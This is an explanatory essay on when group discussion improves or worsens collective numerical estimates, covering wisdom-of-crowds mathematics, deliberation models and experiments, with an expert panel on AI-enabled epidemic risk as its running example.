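# When group discussion improves or degrades collective estimates, and what this implies for expert panels on the future of AI

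## What is being compared when a group talks before it estimates

When nobody can look up or calculate a number, governments and companies often ask a group of people to estimate it. The members can answer separately and have their answers combined by a formula, or they can discuss the question first. Psychologists have compared the two procedures since at least the 1930s, and discussion improved the estimate in some of their studies and worsened it in others.

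Suppose a government office wants to know how likely it is that, by 2035, someone will use an AI system to help start an epidemic. It consults a machine-learning researcher who knows what the systems can do, a specialist in biosecurity (the prevention of deliberate or accidental releases of dangerous organisms) who knows which laboratory steps amateurs usually fail at, and an economist who studies how fast people take up new tools. To get the single probability it needs, the office can collect three estimates by e-mail and average them, or it can have the specialists meet for an afternoon first.

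Researchers call people who answer separately a nominal group, or a statistical group, because only the formula that combines their answers makes them a group. People who discuss the question before giving a joint answer, or before revising their own answers, form an interacting group. Many procedures fall between the two. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2015) describes the Delphi method, in which members first judge alone and a moderator then shares everyone's judgments and reasons anonymously. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) arranges all such procedures by how much information members exchange, from a plain vote to free discussion.

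The formula is usually the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) or the median (the middle answer when they are sorted by size). Both did well in the field's founding example, a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a livestock fair in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton wrote up in 1907. The median guess was less than 1 percent too high and the mean was exactly right, according to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022). Most of the entrants were probably butchers and farmers, so the group was somewhat like an expert panel.

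### How a group's error relates to its members' errors

Four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. They answer 40, 90, 140 and 170, and their mean is 110.

| Estimate | Distance from the truth (100) | Squared | Distance from the mean (110) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −60 | 3,600 | −70 | 4,900 |
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −20 | 400 |
| 140 | 40 | 1,600 | 30 | 900 |
| 170 | 70 | 4,900 | 60 | 3,600 |
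| Average | 10 | 2,550 | 0 | 2,450 |

The group error is the squared distance between the mean and the truth, here 10 × 10 = 100. The individual error is the average of the members' own squared distances from the truth, 2,550. Diversity is the variance of the answers around their mean, 2,450. The three quantities always fit together in the same way:

individual error = group error + diversity

2,550 = 100 + 2,450

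The proof starts from each member's distance from the truth, which equals that member's distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth (for the lowest answer, −60 = −70 + 10). Squaring this sum gives the squares of the two distances plus a cross term, which is twice their product. The cross terms cancel across the group because distances from a mean add up to zero. This leaves the identity, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem.

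Since a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of a group's mean can never exceed the average squared error of its members. This holds for people who guess at random as well as for experts, but it holds only for the mean. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out that the median (115 in the example) is always at least as close to the truth as half of the members' estimates are.

Increasing diversity does not necessarily reduce group error, though some readers have inferred from the identity that it must. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) explains that the same answers determine both diversity and individual error, so nobody can raise one while holding the other fixed. If the highest of the four people says 250 instead of 170, diversity rises from 2,450 to 6,050, but the mean moves to 130 and the group error rises from 100 to 900.

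### Independence and shared error

If all four people then answer another 30 too high, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty table, their estimates become 70, 120, 170 and 200. The group error grows from 100 to 1,600. Diversity is still 2,450 because the answers are exactly as far apart as before, so an observer who did not know the truth would see nothing wrong.

The extra 30 is a shared error, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Averaging removes independent errors, because they tend to fall on both sides of the truth and cancel. Two people's errors are independent when knowing the size and direction of one doesn't help predict the other.

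Judges on real panels share some of their errors. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models judges who have both chance variation and a lasting bias, part of which is common to people with the same training. In this model, *k* judges whose biases correlate at *r* remove bias about as well as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 independent judges. Even a correlation of 0.3 reduces twelve judges to 2.8, and adding more judges would never bring the figure up to four. Meanwhile, the chance variation in the twelve judges' average falls to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel's estimate looks steadier while staying nearly as biased. Averaging does not reduce a bias that every available judge has in full. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*,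 had already reached the general conclusion that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

It is hard to establish how much experts' errors cancel out. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari examined 15,455 forecasting contests from a survey in which an average of 35 economists predict figures such as unemployment and inflation. They reasoned that if errors mostly cancelled, lopsided sets of forecasts should have less accurate means than symmetrical ones. They found almost no correlation (0.03) between a set's asymmetry and the error of its mean. The test is imperfect because a perfectly symmetrical set of forecasts can still be centred on the wrong value, but the result does not support the popular view that individual errors simply cancel out.

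### Better than what?

A claim that discussion improved an estimate needs a baseline, and researchers have used at least three. Hill's 1982 review of fifty years of experiments already distinguished them.

The most lenient baseline is the average member, meaning the expected error of one member chosen at random. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if its combined answer has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's answer. Because of the identity, a plain average of the members' estimates passes this test even if the group never talks.

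A stricter baseline is the average of the same members' answers before any discussion. It isolates the effect of discussion, since the people and their initial knowledge are the same in both cases. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) used this baseline in *Wise teamwork* to judge 969 face-to-face discussions.

A group's estimate can also be compared with that of its best member. This standard is demanding and slightly unfair, because the best member on a single question may just have been lucky, and nobody knows who it was until the answer is known. Picking an expert in advance often works less well than averaging. *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) reports that the average is often more accurate than the member whom the group regards as most knowledgeable. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individuals on single questions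 but at about the 85th across a whole topic, because even the best individuals had occasional bad misses.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether discussion helps. Hill found that interacting groups typically perform about as well as their second-best member. In the four-person example, that member answered 140, with a squared error of 1,600. If the group settled on 140 after discussion, a researcher who compared that answer with the average member (2,550) would correctly report that discussion helped. A researcher who compared it with the mean of the first answers would also be correct to report that discussion multiplied the squared error by sixteen.

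Cooke and Kernaghan (1987), in *Estimating the Difference Between Group Versus Individual Performance on Problem-Solving Tasks*, scored the same 61 groups by several methods and got different estimates of how much the groups had gained from interacting, although the groups generally outperformed their individual members. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, point out that researchers also cause confusion by measuring different errors after a discussion. Some measure the error of each member's revised answer and others measure the error of the group's average, and these can move in opposite directions.

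The gaps between baselines also depend on the panel. Among the economists, a randomly chosen forecaster was off by about 22 percent, the crowd by about 20 percent and the winner of each contest by about 15 percent. Averaging reduced the error only slightly, as one would expect from professionals whose errors have much in common.

For the office with its three specialists, the right baseline is the average of their first answers. The office can calculate that average without holding a meeting, so an afternoon of discussion is worthwhile only if it produces a more accurate estimate.

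### What talk can add, and what it can spoil

Hastie and colleagues distinguish two ways a group can become more accurate than its members. Averaging estimates reduces error without any discussion, while pooling information requires members to talk. Their clearest example of pooling is estimating the number of stations on Chicago's elevated railway. Students who live along different lines each know part of the network, and by talking they can assemble a fuller picture than any of them began with. Discussion helps little when everyone is looking at the same jar of beans, or when nobody in the group knows anything useful about the question.

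Experiments have also found several ways discussion can go wrong. In an experiment with 144 participants, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that merely seeing other people's answers can make a crowd less accurate on simple factual questions. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2017) compared interacting groups with nominal groups and found that discussion could match averaging on some tasks if people had first made separate estimates, but that it harmed accuracy if they had not. Groups often fail to find the right option in hidden-profile experiments, where the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option and only facts held by single members reveal the right one. In group polarization, discussion moves the members' average position further in the direction they already leaned.

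### How questions about AI differ

Laboratory questions usually have an answer that the experimenter knows, but a question about AI in 2035 has no answer yet, and some questions about AI may never get a clear one. Collins notes in *Group deliberation* that even after an election, nobody can mark a single forecast of 30 percent as correct or incorrect. Of the three quantities in the identity, a panel can calculate only diversity on the day it meets, because the other two require the truth. Members can therefore see that their estimates are getting closer together, but not whether they are getting closer to the right answer. They also cannot easily give more weight to those with the best record. One successful measure in the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues (2014) studied was to put the top performers together in teams, which is possible only when earlier questions have been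 resolved.

The answers can also range very widely. If four experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1, 1, 5 and 50 percent, their mean is 14 percent, their median is 3 percent, and their geometric mean (the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together) is about 2.2 percent. Without the highest answer, the mean falls to 2 percent. The choice of formula, or of a single panelist, may therefore affect the result more than anything the experts say to each other. Squared error also distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. If the disaster does not happen, the outcome counts as 0 and forecasts of 0.1 and 1 percent both have errors close to zero, although a tenfold difference in risk could decide whether a government acts. Forecasts of the year in which AI will reach some ability add a further difficulty because they have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100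 percent.

People who follow AI closely are likely to have read many of the same papers and seen the same test results, so their errors may overlap. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on one-off forecasts by judges with no track record, points out that the bias from shared information does not diminish as the crowd grows. Inviting thirty machine-learning researchers instead of ten would do little to reduce it.

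Other knowledge is split by field, and averaging underuses it. Suppose three specialists would all start from 20 percent on the evidence they share. Each also knows one fact, unknown to the others, that justifies adding ten points, and the three facts add up. Each specialist answers 30 percent, so the average is 30 percent, but someone who knew all three facts would say 50. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes the general problem, which is that an average gives shared information its proper weight but private information too little. Discussion could bring the three facts together, provided that the specialists mention them and believe one another, though an economist cannot readily check a claim about laboratory technique. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, are optimistic on this point, because people in small groups without time pressure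 tend to give more weight to a well-argued opinion than to one merely stated with confidence.

The office cannot tell from the numbers alone which situation a panel is in, so it would have to ask the panelists for their reasons. If three specialists each answer 30 percent and each has a separate reason for the extra ten points, 50 percent is the better estimate. But the same three answers could equally come from people who have read the same report, and then the evidence supports only 30 percent.

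## Formal models of when talk helps

Some mathematical models treat a discussion as an exchange of numbers, in which people hear one another's estimates and adjust their own. Others treat it as an exchange of evidence, in which people learn new facts. Only an exchange of evidence could take the office's three specialists from 30 percent each to the 50 percent that their separate facts jointly support, because a weighted average of three estimates of 30 percent is always 30 percent.

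### Discussion as repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the standard model of how people revise numerical estimates after exchanging them in 1974. In each round, each member replaces their estimate with a weighted mean of everyone's estimates, including their own. The weights represent how much attention the member gives each person. Each member's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

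In the earlier example, where the truth was 100, Ann estimated 40, Bob 90, Carol 140 and Dan 170. Suppose Carol is the most persuasive of the four.

| Member | First estimate | Weights | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 0.3 on herself, 0.7 on Carol | 110 |
| Bob | 90 | 0.4 on himself, 0.6 on Carol | 120 |
| Carol | 140 | 0.8 on herself, 0.2 on Bob | 130 |
| Dan | 170 | 1.0 on Carol | 140 |

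Three of the four are now closer to the truth, and individual error has fallen from 2,550 to 750. But the mean has moved from 110 to 125, so group error has risen from 100 to 625. A second round with the same weights gives 124, 126, 128 and 130, and further rounds bring everyone to 127.5.

Pilgrim and Becker explain how both things can happen at once. Subtracting the error identity before the discussion from the same identity afterwards gives:

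change in individual error = change in group error + change in diversity

−1,800 = 525 − 2,325

However people revise their answers, individual error changes more favourably than group error whenever their estimates move closer together. If the estimates converge completely, individual error rises only if group error increases by more than the original diversity. In the example, the four would have to agree on a number more than about 50 away from the truth for that to happen. Panelists can therefore be right that they learned something from a discussion that made the panel's average worse. The fall of 1,800 in individual error matters if they go on to make separate decisions, but an office that uses only the average is affected by the rise of 525 in group error.

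Whether group error rises or falls depends on who has influence. A member's influence is the weight that their first estimate has in the new group mean. Carol's is 77.5 percent, Bob's 15 percent, Ann's 7.5 percent and Dan's zero. If all four had equal influence, the mean would stay at 110, and talking would improve the members' own estimates without changing the group's.

Pilgrim and Becker measure the concentration of influence by its standard deviation divided by its mean. For four people this runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1.73, when one person decides everything. Here it is 1.23. Multiplying this by the correlation between influence and first estimates (0.246) and by the standard deviation of those estimates (49.5) gives the shift in the mean, which is 15.

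To find out whether such a shift goes towards the truth, Pilgrim and Becker compare group calibration (here, the tendency of accurate members to have more influence) with herding (the tendency of members close to the average to have more). Both are present in the example:

- Weighting the members' squared distances from the truth by influence gives an average of 1,525. That is 1,025 below the plain average of 2,550, so the more accurate members did have more influence.
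- Doing the same with squared distances from the mean gives 1,125, which is 1,325 below the plain average of 2,450. Members near the average had more influence too, and by a larger margin.

The formula divides the excess of herding over calibration by twice the mean's original distance from the truth: (1,325 − 1,025) / (2 × 10) = 15. The mean therefore moves 15 further from the truth. Ann's guess of 40 was poor, but it had held the average down, and the discussion removed most of its effect.

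Calibration can also be too strong. If everyone had adopted the answer of Bob, the most accurate member, the mean would have gone from 10 above the truth to 10 below it, and group error would still be 100. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) cites the general result that repeated averaging leads large societies to the truth only if nobody keeps a dominant influence.

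### What happened in 2,236 trials

Pilgrim and Becker then reanalysed data from six earlier papers, covering 2,236 trials in which one group worked on one question. Participants saw one another's numbers in three of the papers, used text chat in two, and talked face to face in one. Estimates moved closer together in 90 percent of the trials and further apart in 9 percent. Where they converged, diversity fell by about 64 percent on average. The equation is an arithmetical identity that would fit any data, so its almost perfect fit here is not informative. The informative results are how regularly people converged and how their accuracy changed.

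When a group improved, participants who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse. This was true even when the group got worse, if its members had discussed openly or had exchanged numbers with everyone having the same number of contacts. In networks built around central individuals, however, revisions did no better than chance when the group got worse.

The reanalysis also checked whether experts became less accurate. Pilgrim and Becker ranked each person by accuracy on other questions, so that a lucky first answer wouldn't count as expertise. Even the most accurate quarter tended to improve, and the benefit did not vary detectably with skill. But a quarter of the participants is a broad group and could include a few real experts who lost accuracy. In theory, an expert should always give the group's average some weight. If the expert's errors have a quarter of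 the variance of the group average's errors, and the two are independent, the best weight on the expert's own view is 0.8.

Pilgrim and Becker could not measure influence in these data, so they could not measure calibration or herding. The reanalysis supports their claim that individuals usually benefit, but it does not test their explanation of why some groups improve and others get worse.

### Where the group starts

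Real people also hold on to their first answers. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) simulated 100 people whose estimates were pulled both towards the current average and back towards their own first estimate. The same amount of influence helped some groups and harmed others, depending on their initial estimates. Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad in general.

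In their explanation, when many people estimate low and a few estimate very high, the arithmetic mean is above most of the estimates. Most people who move towards that mean therefore raise their estimates, which helps if the truth is well above the typical estimate and harms if it is below.

Forecasts of unlikely disasters often have this shape. The four experts in the earlier example put the chance of a disaster at 0.1, 1, 5 and 50 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. If each moves halfway to the mean, the mean doesn't change, but the median rises from 3 to 8.5 percent and the geometric mean from 2.2 to 11.3 percent. A panel that reports its median would nearly triple its estimate just because its members saw an average, even though none of them had learned anything about the disaster.

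### Discussion as an exchange of evidence

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2022) models the sharing of facts and arguments in a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each piece of evidence is a number whose sign shows which option it favours and whose size shows how strongly. Evidence tends to favour the correct option, but any single piece can mislead. Each member adds up the pieces they hold and votes for the option the total favours.

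In the discussion that then follows, each member shares each piece of their evidence with some probability. Each listener has some probability of absorbing a shared piece, which means understanding it and taking it into account. Afterwards everyone adds up their evidence again and the group votes again.

Suppose the office asks its three specialists to vote on whether someone will use an AI system to help start an epidemic by 2035. Each piece of evidence below has a number, which is positive if the evidence favours "yes". The researcher and the economist have both read about a striking test of a new system (+2). The economist also knows how slowly people take up such tools (−1). The biosecurity specialist has not heard of the test but knows a laboratory step at which nearly all amateurs fail (−4).

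| Specialist | Evidence at first | First vote | Total after hearing about the laboratory step | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | +2 | Yes | −2 | No |
| Economist | +2, −1 | Yes | −3 | No |
| Biosecurity specialist | −4 | No | −4 | No |

The first vote is two to one for "yes", although the three pieces of evidence add up to −3 if each counts once. Dietrich and Spiekermann would see two failures here. The vote overcounts widespread evidence, because the test result affects two ballots. It also doesn't reflect how unequal the members' evidence is, because the specialist's strong reason and the economist's weak total get one ballot each. When the specialist explains the laboratory step, the members' evidence becomes more equal in strength and the panel votes in line with the total. The overcounting gets somewhat worse, because the laboratory step now affects three ballots, the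 test result two and the slow uptake only one. This does no harm in this case, because the most widespread piece points the same way as the total.

A vote can fail in a third way, by missing evidence that matters only when combined. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a group that wants to select a political candidate only if she is a centrist. One voter's noisy information places her far to the left, and another's places her far to the right. Each voter alone would reject her, but the two reports together suggest she is near the centre. The researcher and the biosecurity specialist could be in a similar position if one knows that AI systems can now coach a novice through some procedure and the other knows that this procedure was the last serious obstacle. In the model, discussion never makes this failure worse for facts that somebody already held, because nobody forgets anything.

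Even ideal discussion has limited accuracy, because the evidence itself may mislead. With five pieces of evidence and the amount of noise that Dietrich and Spiekermann use in their simulations, someone who knew all five would choose correctly about 87 percent of the time. They prove that a large group approaches this accuracy without talking if every member has a better than 87 percent chance of holding each piece, which is a demanding condition. The two figures are close only by coincidence. With discussion, a 20 percent initial chance of holding each piece is enough if members absorb 85 percent of what others share and people keep sharing as the group grows. But in the basic model, discussion cannot supply a fact that no member holds, so obtaining one would require inviting more people.

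### How sharing evidence can backfire

Dietrich and Spiekermann then simulated groups of nine, with a million runs for each setting. Discussion usually helped. It could lower the majority's accuracy in four kinds of case:

- members' evidence overlaps little or not at all
- members share very little but absorb nearly everything they hear
- some pieces of evidence are far easier to share than others
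- some pieces are far easier to absorb than others

Each time, the cause was that discussion spread a few pieces of evidence to almost everyone. Those pieces then counted in almost every vote, which made the overcounting of widespread evidence worse.

A panel with one expert from each field most resembles the case where each member has entirely separate evidence. Suppose nine people each hold a different piece of evidence, with the same noise as before. Each person is right 69 percent of the time. A majority vote without discussion is right 89 percent of the time, and someone who knew all nine pieces would be right 93 percent of the time, so discussion can add at most about four percentage points. If discussion conveys only one randomly chosen piece to everybody, the majority's accuracy drops to about 80 percent, because all nine votes now contain the error in that piece. Discussion still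 helps if it conveys nearly all the evidence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann consider such a complete separation artificial. They add that classical voting theorems implicitly assume it, which has made discussion look less useful than it is. A panel on AI falls in between, because its members bring knowledge from different fields but have often read the same reports about AI.

Differences in how easily panel members can communicate their evidence are harder to dismiss. In a modified example, only the researcher knows the test result, which now counts +3, while the biosecurity specialist and the economist each have knowledge that counts −2. The first vote is two to one for "no", which agrees with the total of −1. The researcher can put a test score on one slide, but the specialist may need hours to explain why laboratory work so often goes wrong. If only the score gets across, the specialist and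 the economist both move to +1 and the panel unanimously votes "yes". If everything gets across, all three reach −1 and the panel unanimously votes "no". The office could not tell from the final vote which of these discussions had taken place.

From these results Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that everyone should share a substantial part of what they know and that no piece of evidence should have an advantage over another, though some members may talk or absorb more than others. Their conclusion is a conjecture based on simulations, and they describe a few contrived groups for which it fails. A panel drawn from several fields would have to set aside the most time for the evidence that is hardest to explain, which most meetings probably don't do.

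### When only dissenters speak up

Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote is almost certain to be right in a large enough group, provided voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Results of this type are called jury theorems. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) prove a much less reassuring jury theorem for voters who talk to each other.

In this model, people share evidence to change the outcome. The group takes a provisional vote, and members who disagree with the majority share all the evidence for their side that is not yet public. Everyone takes it into account, and the group votes again, repeating the process until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing to add. Every piece of evidence counts equally, and the right option is the one with more pieces in its favour.

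Bauer and Haret give an example in which three people hold three pieces of evidence each. Five of the nine pieces support the right option and four support the wrong one. Two people favour the right option. The third favours the wrong one and persuades them both by disclosing two pieces of evidence for it. Since all three now agree, nobody has a reason to bring up the undisclosed evidence for the right option, and the discussion ends with everyone choosing the wrong one.

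For very large groups, the result depends on how much people know beforehand. Suppose 60 pieces of evidence support the right option and 40 support the wrong one, and everyone starts with the same odd number of pieces, drawn at random (an odd number prevents ties).

| Pieces each member starts with | Vote before discussion | Vote after the dissenters' first disclosure | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
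| Up to 40 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Between 40 and 65 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Between 69 and 80 | Right | Right | Right |

In a large group, the dissenters between them hold all 40 pieces of evidence for the wrong option. If nobody started with more than 40 pieces, nobody has enough evidence for the right option to resist, and the group agrees on the wrong answer. If people started with somewhat more, a minority keeps favouring the right option. Its members become the new dissenters, disclose all 60 pieces for the right option and persuade everyone else to return to it.

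Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, large groups have good prospects if their members absorb evidence well. In Bauer and Haret's model, everyone absorbs all the evidence disclosed, but a larger group can still be more likely to end up wrong because of who speaks and when the discussion stops. If supporters of the majority view also had to disclose their evidence, the group would always find the right option, since more evidence supports it. A chair could therefore avoid this failure by asking the majority for its reasons too and keeping the discussion open after everyone agrees.

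Bauer and Haret think that people starting with too little evidence is perhaps the most realistic case. In their simulations, paradoxically, a group whose members each know little can do better if evidence for the right option is slightly harder to find, because that option's supporters then begin as the minority and have a reason to speak. However, the theorem describes groups that grow without limit. The boundaries in the table are less sharp for smaller groups, so the theorem doesn't give exact odds for a panel of ten.

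### How realistic the assumptions are

The equation that links individual and group error holds however people behave, but the analysis of herding and calibration assumes that each new estimate is a weighted mean of the old ones. In a laboratory experiment on learning in networks, Agranov found that neither simple averaging nor fully rational updating described participants' behaviour well. Networks with one person at the centre connected to everyone else often did poorly, even when most participants had received accurate information.

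*Talk isn't always cheap* (2026), a simulation study of group decisions, distinguishes influence based on perceived expertise from conformity in search of approval. In the simulations, groups do better when members recognise expertise without isolating anyone, and worse when conformity spreads and silences other views. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) proves that when people influence one another's opinions before a vote, their majority can be less accurate than that of an otherwise identical group without such influence. This is because influence makes votes dependent on one another and brings each voter's accuracy closer to that of a coin toss.

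Honest sharing is another simplification. Dietrich and Spiekermann's probabilities can cover people who cannot or would rather not explain something, but in their basic model nobody chooses what to share according to which side it favours. They point to work in game theory on voters who all want the correct outcome but still have an incentive to manipulate the discussion. For example, an expert who expects colleagues to overrate an alarming result might keep quiet about it. Bauer and Haret's dissenters disclose selectively, but they never bluff, and their listeners cannot reject what they hear. Real panelists can bluff, and they can also reject claims. An economist who doubts a claim about laboratory technique may ignore it, which protects the panel if the claim is misleading but deprives it of evidence if the claim is sound.

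Finally, simply adding up evidence is appropriate only when the errors in each piece are independent. Someone who adds up two closely related test results counts much of the same evidence twice. Dietrich and Spiekermann also give a general version of their model in which members discount related evidence correctly, but real panelists can do that only if they know where each piece comes from.

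## Experiments in which people see each other's numbers

The repeated-averaging model describes people who exchange only numbers. Experimenters can create that situation by seating people at separate computers and showing them one another's answers. The office could do much the same by collecting its specialists' probabilities, e-mailing everyone the list and asking for second answers.

### The Zurich experiment

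Much of the later research responds to *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, an experiment that Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran with 144 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. In each of twelve sessions, twelve students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders there in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row and learned the truth only after the fifth answer. Between answers, the computer showed them one of three things:

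- only their own previous answer
- the arithmetic mean of all twelve answers
- all twelve answers, with a graph of how each person's had changed

Each group answered two of the six questions under each condition, which gave 24 trials per condition. Participants earned 1.40 Swiss francs for any answer within 10 percent of the truth, less for answers within 20 or 40 percent, and nothing for agreeing with the others.

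Most students guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean of the first answers was 2,644. The median was 130 and the geometric mean was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean as the group's estimate and measured errors on a logarithmic scale, on which an answer ten times too high is as far off as one ten times too low.

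They reported three effects of seeing other people's answers. The first was that diversity fell sharply while the group's error changed only slightly.

The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting the answers below and above the truth and taking the smaller count. With twelve answers, this count is 6 if the truth is in the middle and 0 if it is outside the range. Seeing other people's answers lowered the count by about one.

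Finally, students who saw other answers became more confident than those who saw none, although their groups became no more accurate. All these effects were weaker on easier questions.

Despite the paper's title, the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to students moving towards the mean of a skewed set of answers, an effect Mavrodiev and colleagues later simulated. On all six questions the truth lay between the geometric mean and the higher arithmetic mean, so moving towards the arithmetic mean happened to help. But the experiment also shows that relying on the spread of a group's answers is risky. If the office treated the range of its specialists' final answers as the range of plausible values, it would be overconfident.

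### Judging the average or the members

If diversity falls and group error stays the same, the identity linking them to individual error means that individual error must have fallen too. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected on these grounds, comparing the money that students' answers would have earned before and after they saw other students' answers. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied that a group could still suffer from "collective tunnel vision" even when its members' estimates had improved. The members did benefit, but an outsider who wants only the group's average gains little and loses a useful sign of how uncertain the group was.

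In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron reached a more favourable conclusion. About 280 students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions twice. A third worked alone. The rest, in groups of eight to ten, saw their group's first answers and had 90 seconds to discuss them by text chat, so they could exchange brief reasons as well as numbers. Students in groups improved on 12 of the 16 questions, whether they were paid for their own accuracy or their group's, while those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. On the height of the world's tallest building, for example, the median error fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet among group members paid for their own accuracy.

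Gürçay and colleagues then reanalysed the Zurich data with their own measure and statistical tests, found that seeing other answers had helped there too, and concluded that the two sets of data do not conflict. They measured each person's distance from the truth on the ordinary scale, a choice that matters a great deal when guesses are skewed. Suppose the true value is 1,000, and two people answer 100 and 10,000. After seeing their mean, both switch to 5,050. Their average distance from the truth falls from 4,950 to 4,050, so by this measure they have improved. Their arithmetic mean stays the same, but their geometric mean rises from 1,000, the true value, to 5,050.

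In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2021), Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát rescored the Pennsylvania groups by their arithmetic means. The mean became more accurate in 55 percent of trials, which could easily be chance. So although the experiment is good evidence that members benefit from seeing each other's numbers, it is weak evidence about the average that an office would use.

The two experiments also had different results for confidence, possibly because they measured different things. The Zurich students rated how certain they were. The Pennsylvania students in groups estimated how many group members they would outperform, and that number need not rise when everyone feels more certain. It rose on eight of the 16 questions among students paid for their own accuracy, but on only two among students paid for their group's accuracy.

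Payment for group accuracy produced no consistent improvement in Pennsylvania. But *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports a 2019 experiment in which people who could see others' answers moved towards the group mean when they were paid individually, which made their groups less accurate. Rewards for collective performance increased both diversity and accuracy. If that result carries over, panelists who worry about their own reputations for accuracy may conform more than is good for the panel.

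### Equal networks and hubs

Everyone saw the same information in the Zurich groups. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead varied whose answers each person could see. They recruited people online, put 40 in each network and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants first answered alone, then went through two rounds of seeing their contacts' mean answer and revising their own.

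In the equal networks, everyone had four contacts. In the hub networks, one randomly chosen person saw the mean of the other 39 people's answers, and those 39 saw only that person's answer. There were 13 networks of each kind and eight control groups, whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table shows the error of the group mean, measured in standard deviations of the first answers.

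| Condition | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Hub on the same side of the mean as the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Hub on the opposite side from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The mean improved in 12 of the 13 equal networks, though its error fell by only about a ninth on average. Individual error fell more, from 0.99 to 0.76. The mean would not have changed if everyone had given the same weight to their contacts. It moved because less accurate people revised more than accurate people did, even when both were equally far from their contacts' average (the correlation was 0.25). This gave accurate people more influence on the mean, an effect known in the formal models as group calibration.

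The Pennsylvania students behaved similarly. The most accurate members changed their answers less than the others on 12 of the 16 questions, and the least accurate changed theirs more on all 16. People with extreme answers have further to move, which would produce part of this pattern anyway, but Becker, Brackbill and Centola's analysis allows for this.

A hub could help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 80, a hub who answers 150 is further off than the group but still pulls the mean in the right direction. The experimenters also could not have picked good hubs from past results, because accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04). Choosing a hub might work better in a field where some people are reliably more skilled.

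The modest benefit of exchanging numbers did not reappear in a larger experiment. In three earlier experiments that Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát pooled, the group mean improved in 61 percent of trials. They then ran a preregistered experiment with 4,000 people. Half of the participants exchanged only numbers, in 100 groups of 20 that each answered one question five times. The mean improved in 45 of those groups, which is consistent with no effect. Groups tended to improve when their accurate members revised less than the others, and to get worse when those members revised more. The benefit therefore depends on people having some sense of how much they know, but the researchers could not explain why this did not produce an overall gain on their questions.

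### When first answers are skewed

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization, the concentration of influence in a few people, the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that a network's effect also depends on the group's first estimates. A few enormous guesses can dominate an arithmetic mean. A randomly chosen influential member is unlikely to have made one of them, so that member's influence usually pulls the mean towards most of the answers. When the first estimates have no such long tail and are centred near the truth, concentrated influence mostly adds the influential member's error.

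To test this, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments, including those in Zurich and Pennsylvania, with 2,885 participants in total. For each question, they checked whether the first answers fitted a distribution with a long upper tail better than a symmetrical bell curve. Contact between members helped more when the tail was long, and tended to do harm when it was not. But they treated every group as decentralized before contact and centralized afterwards, reasoning that some members always become more influential than others, so their results are better evidence about when contact helps than about which network to choose.

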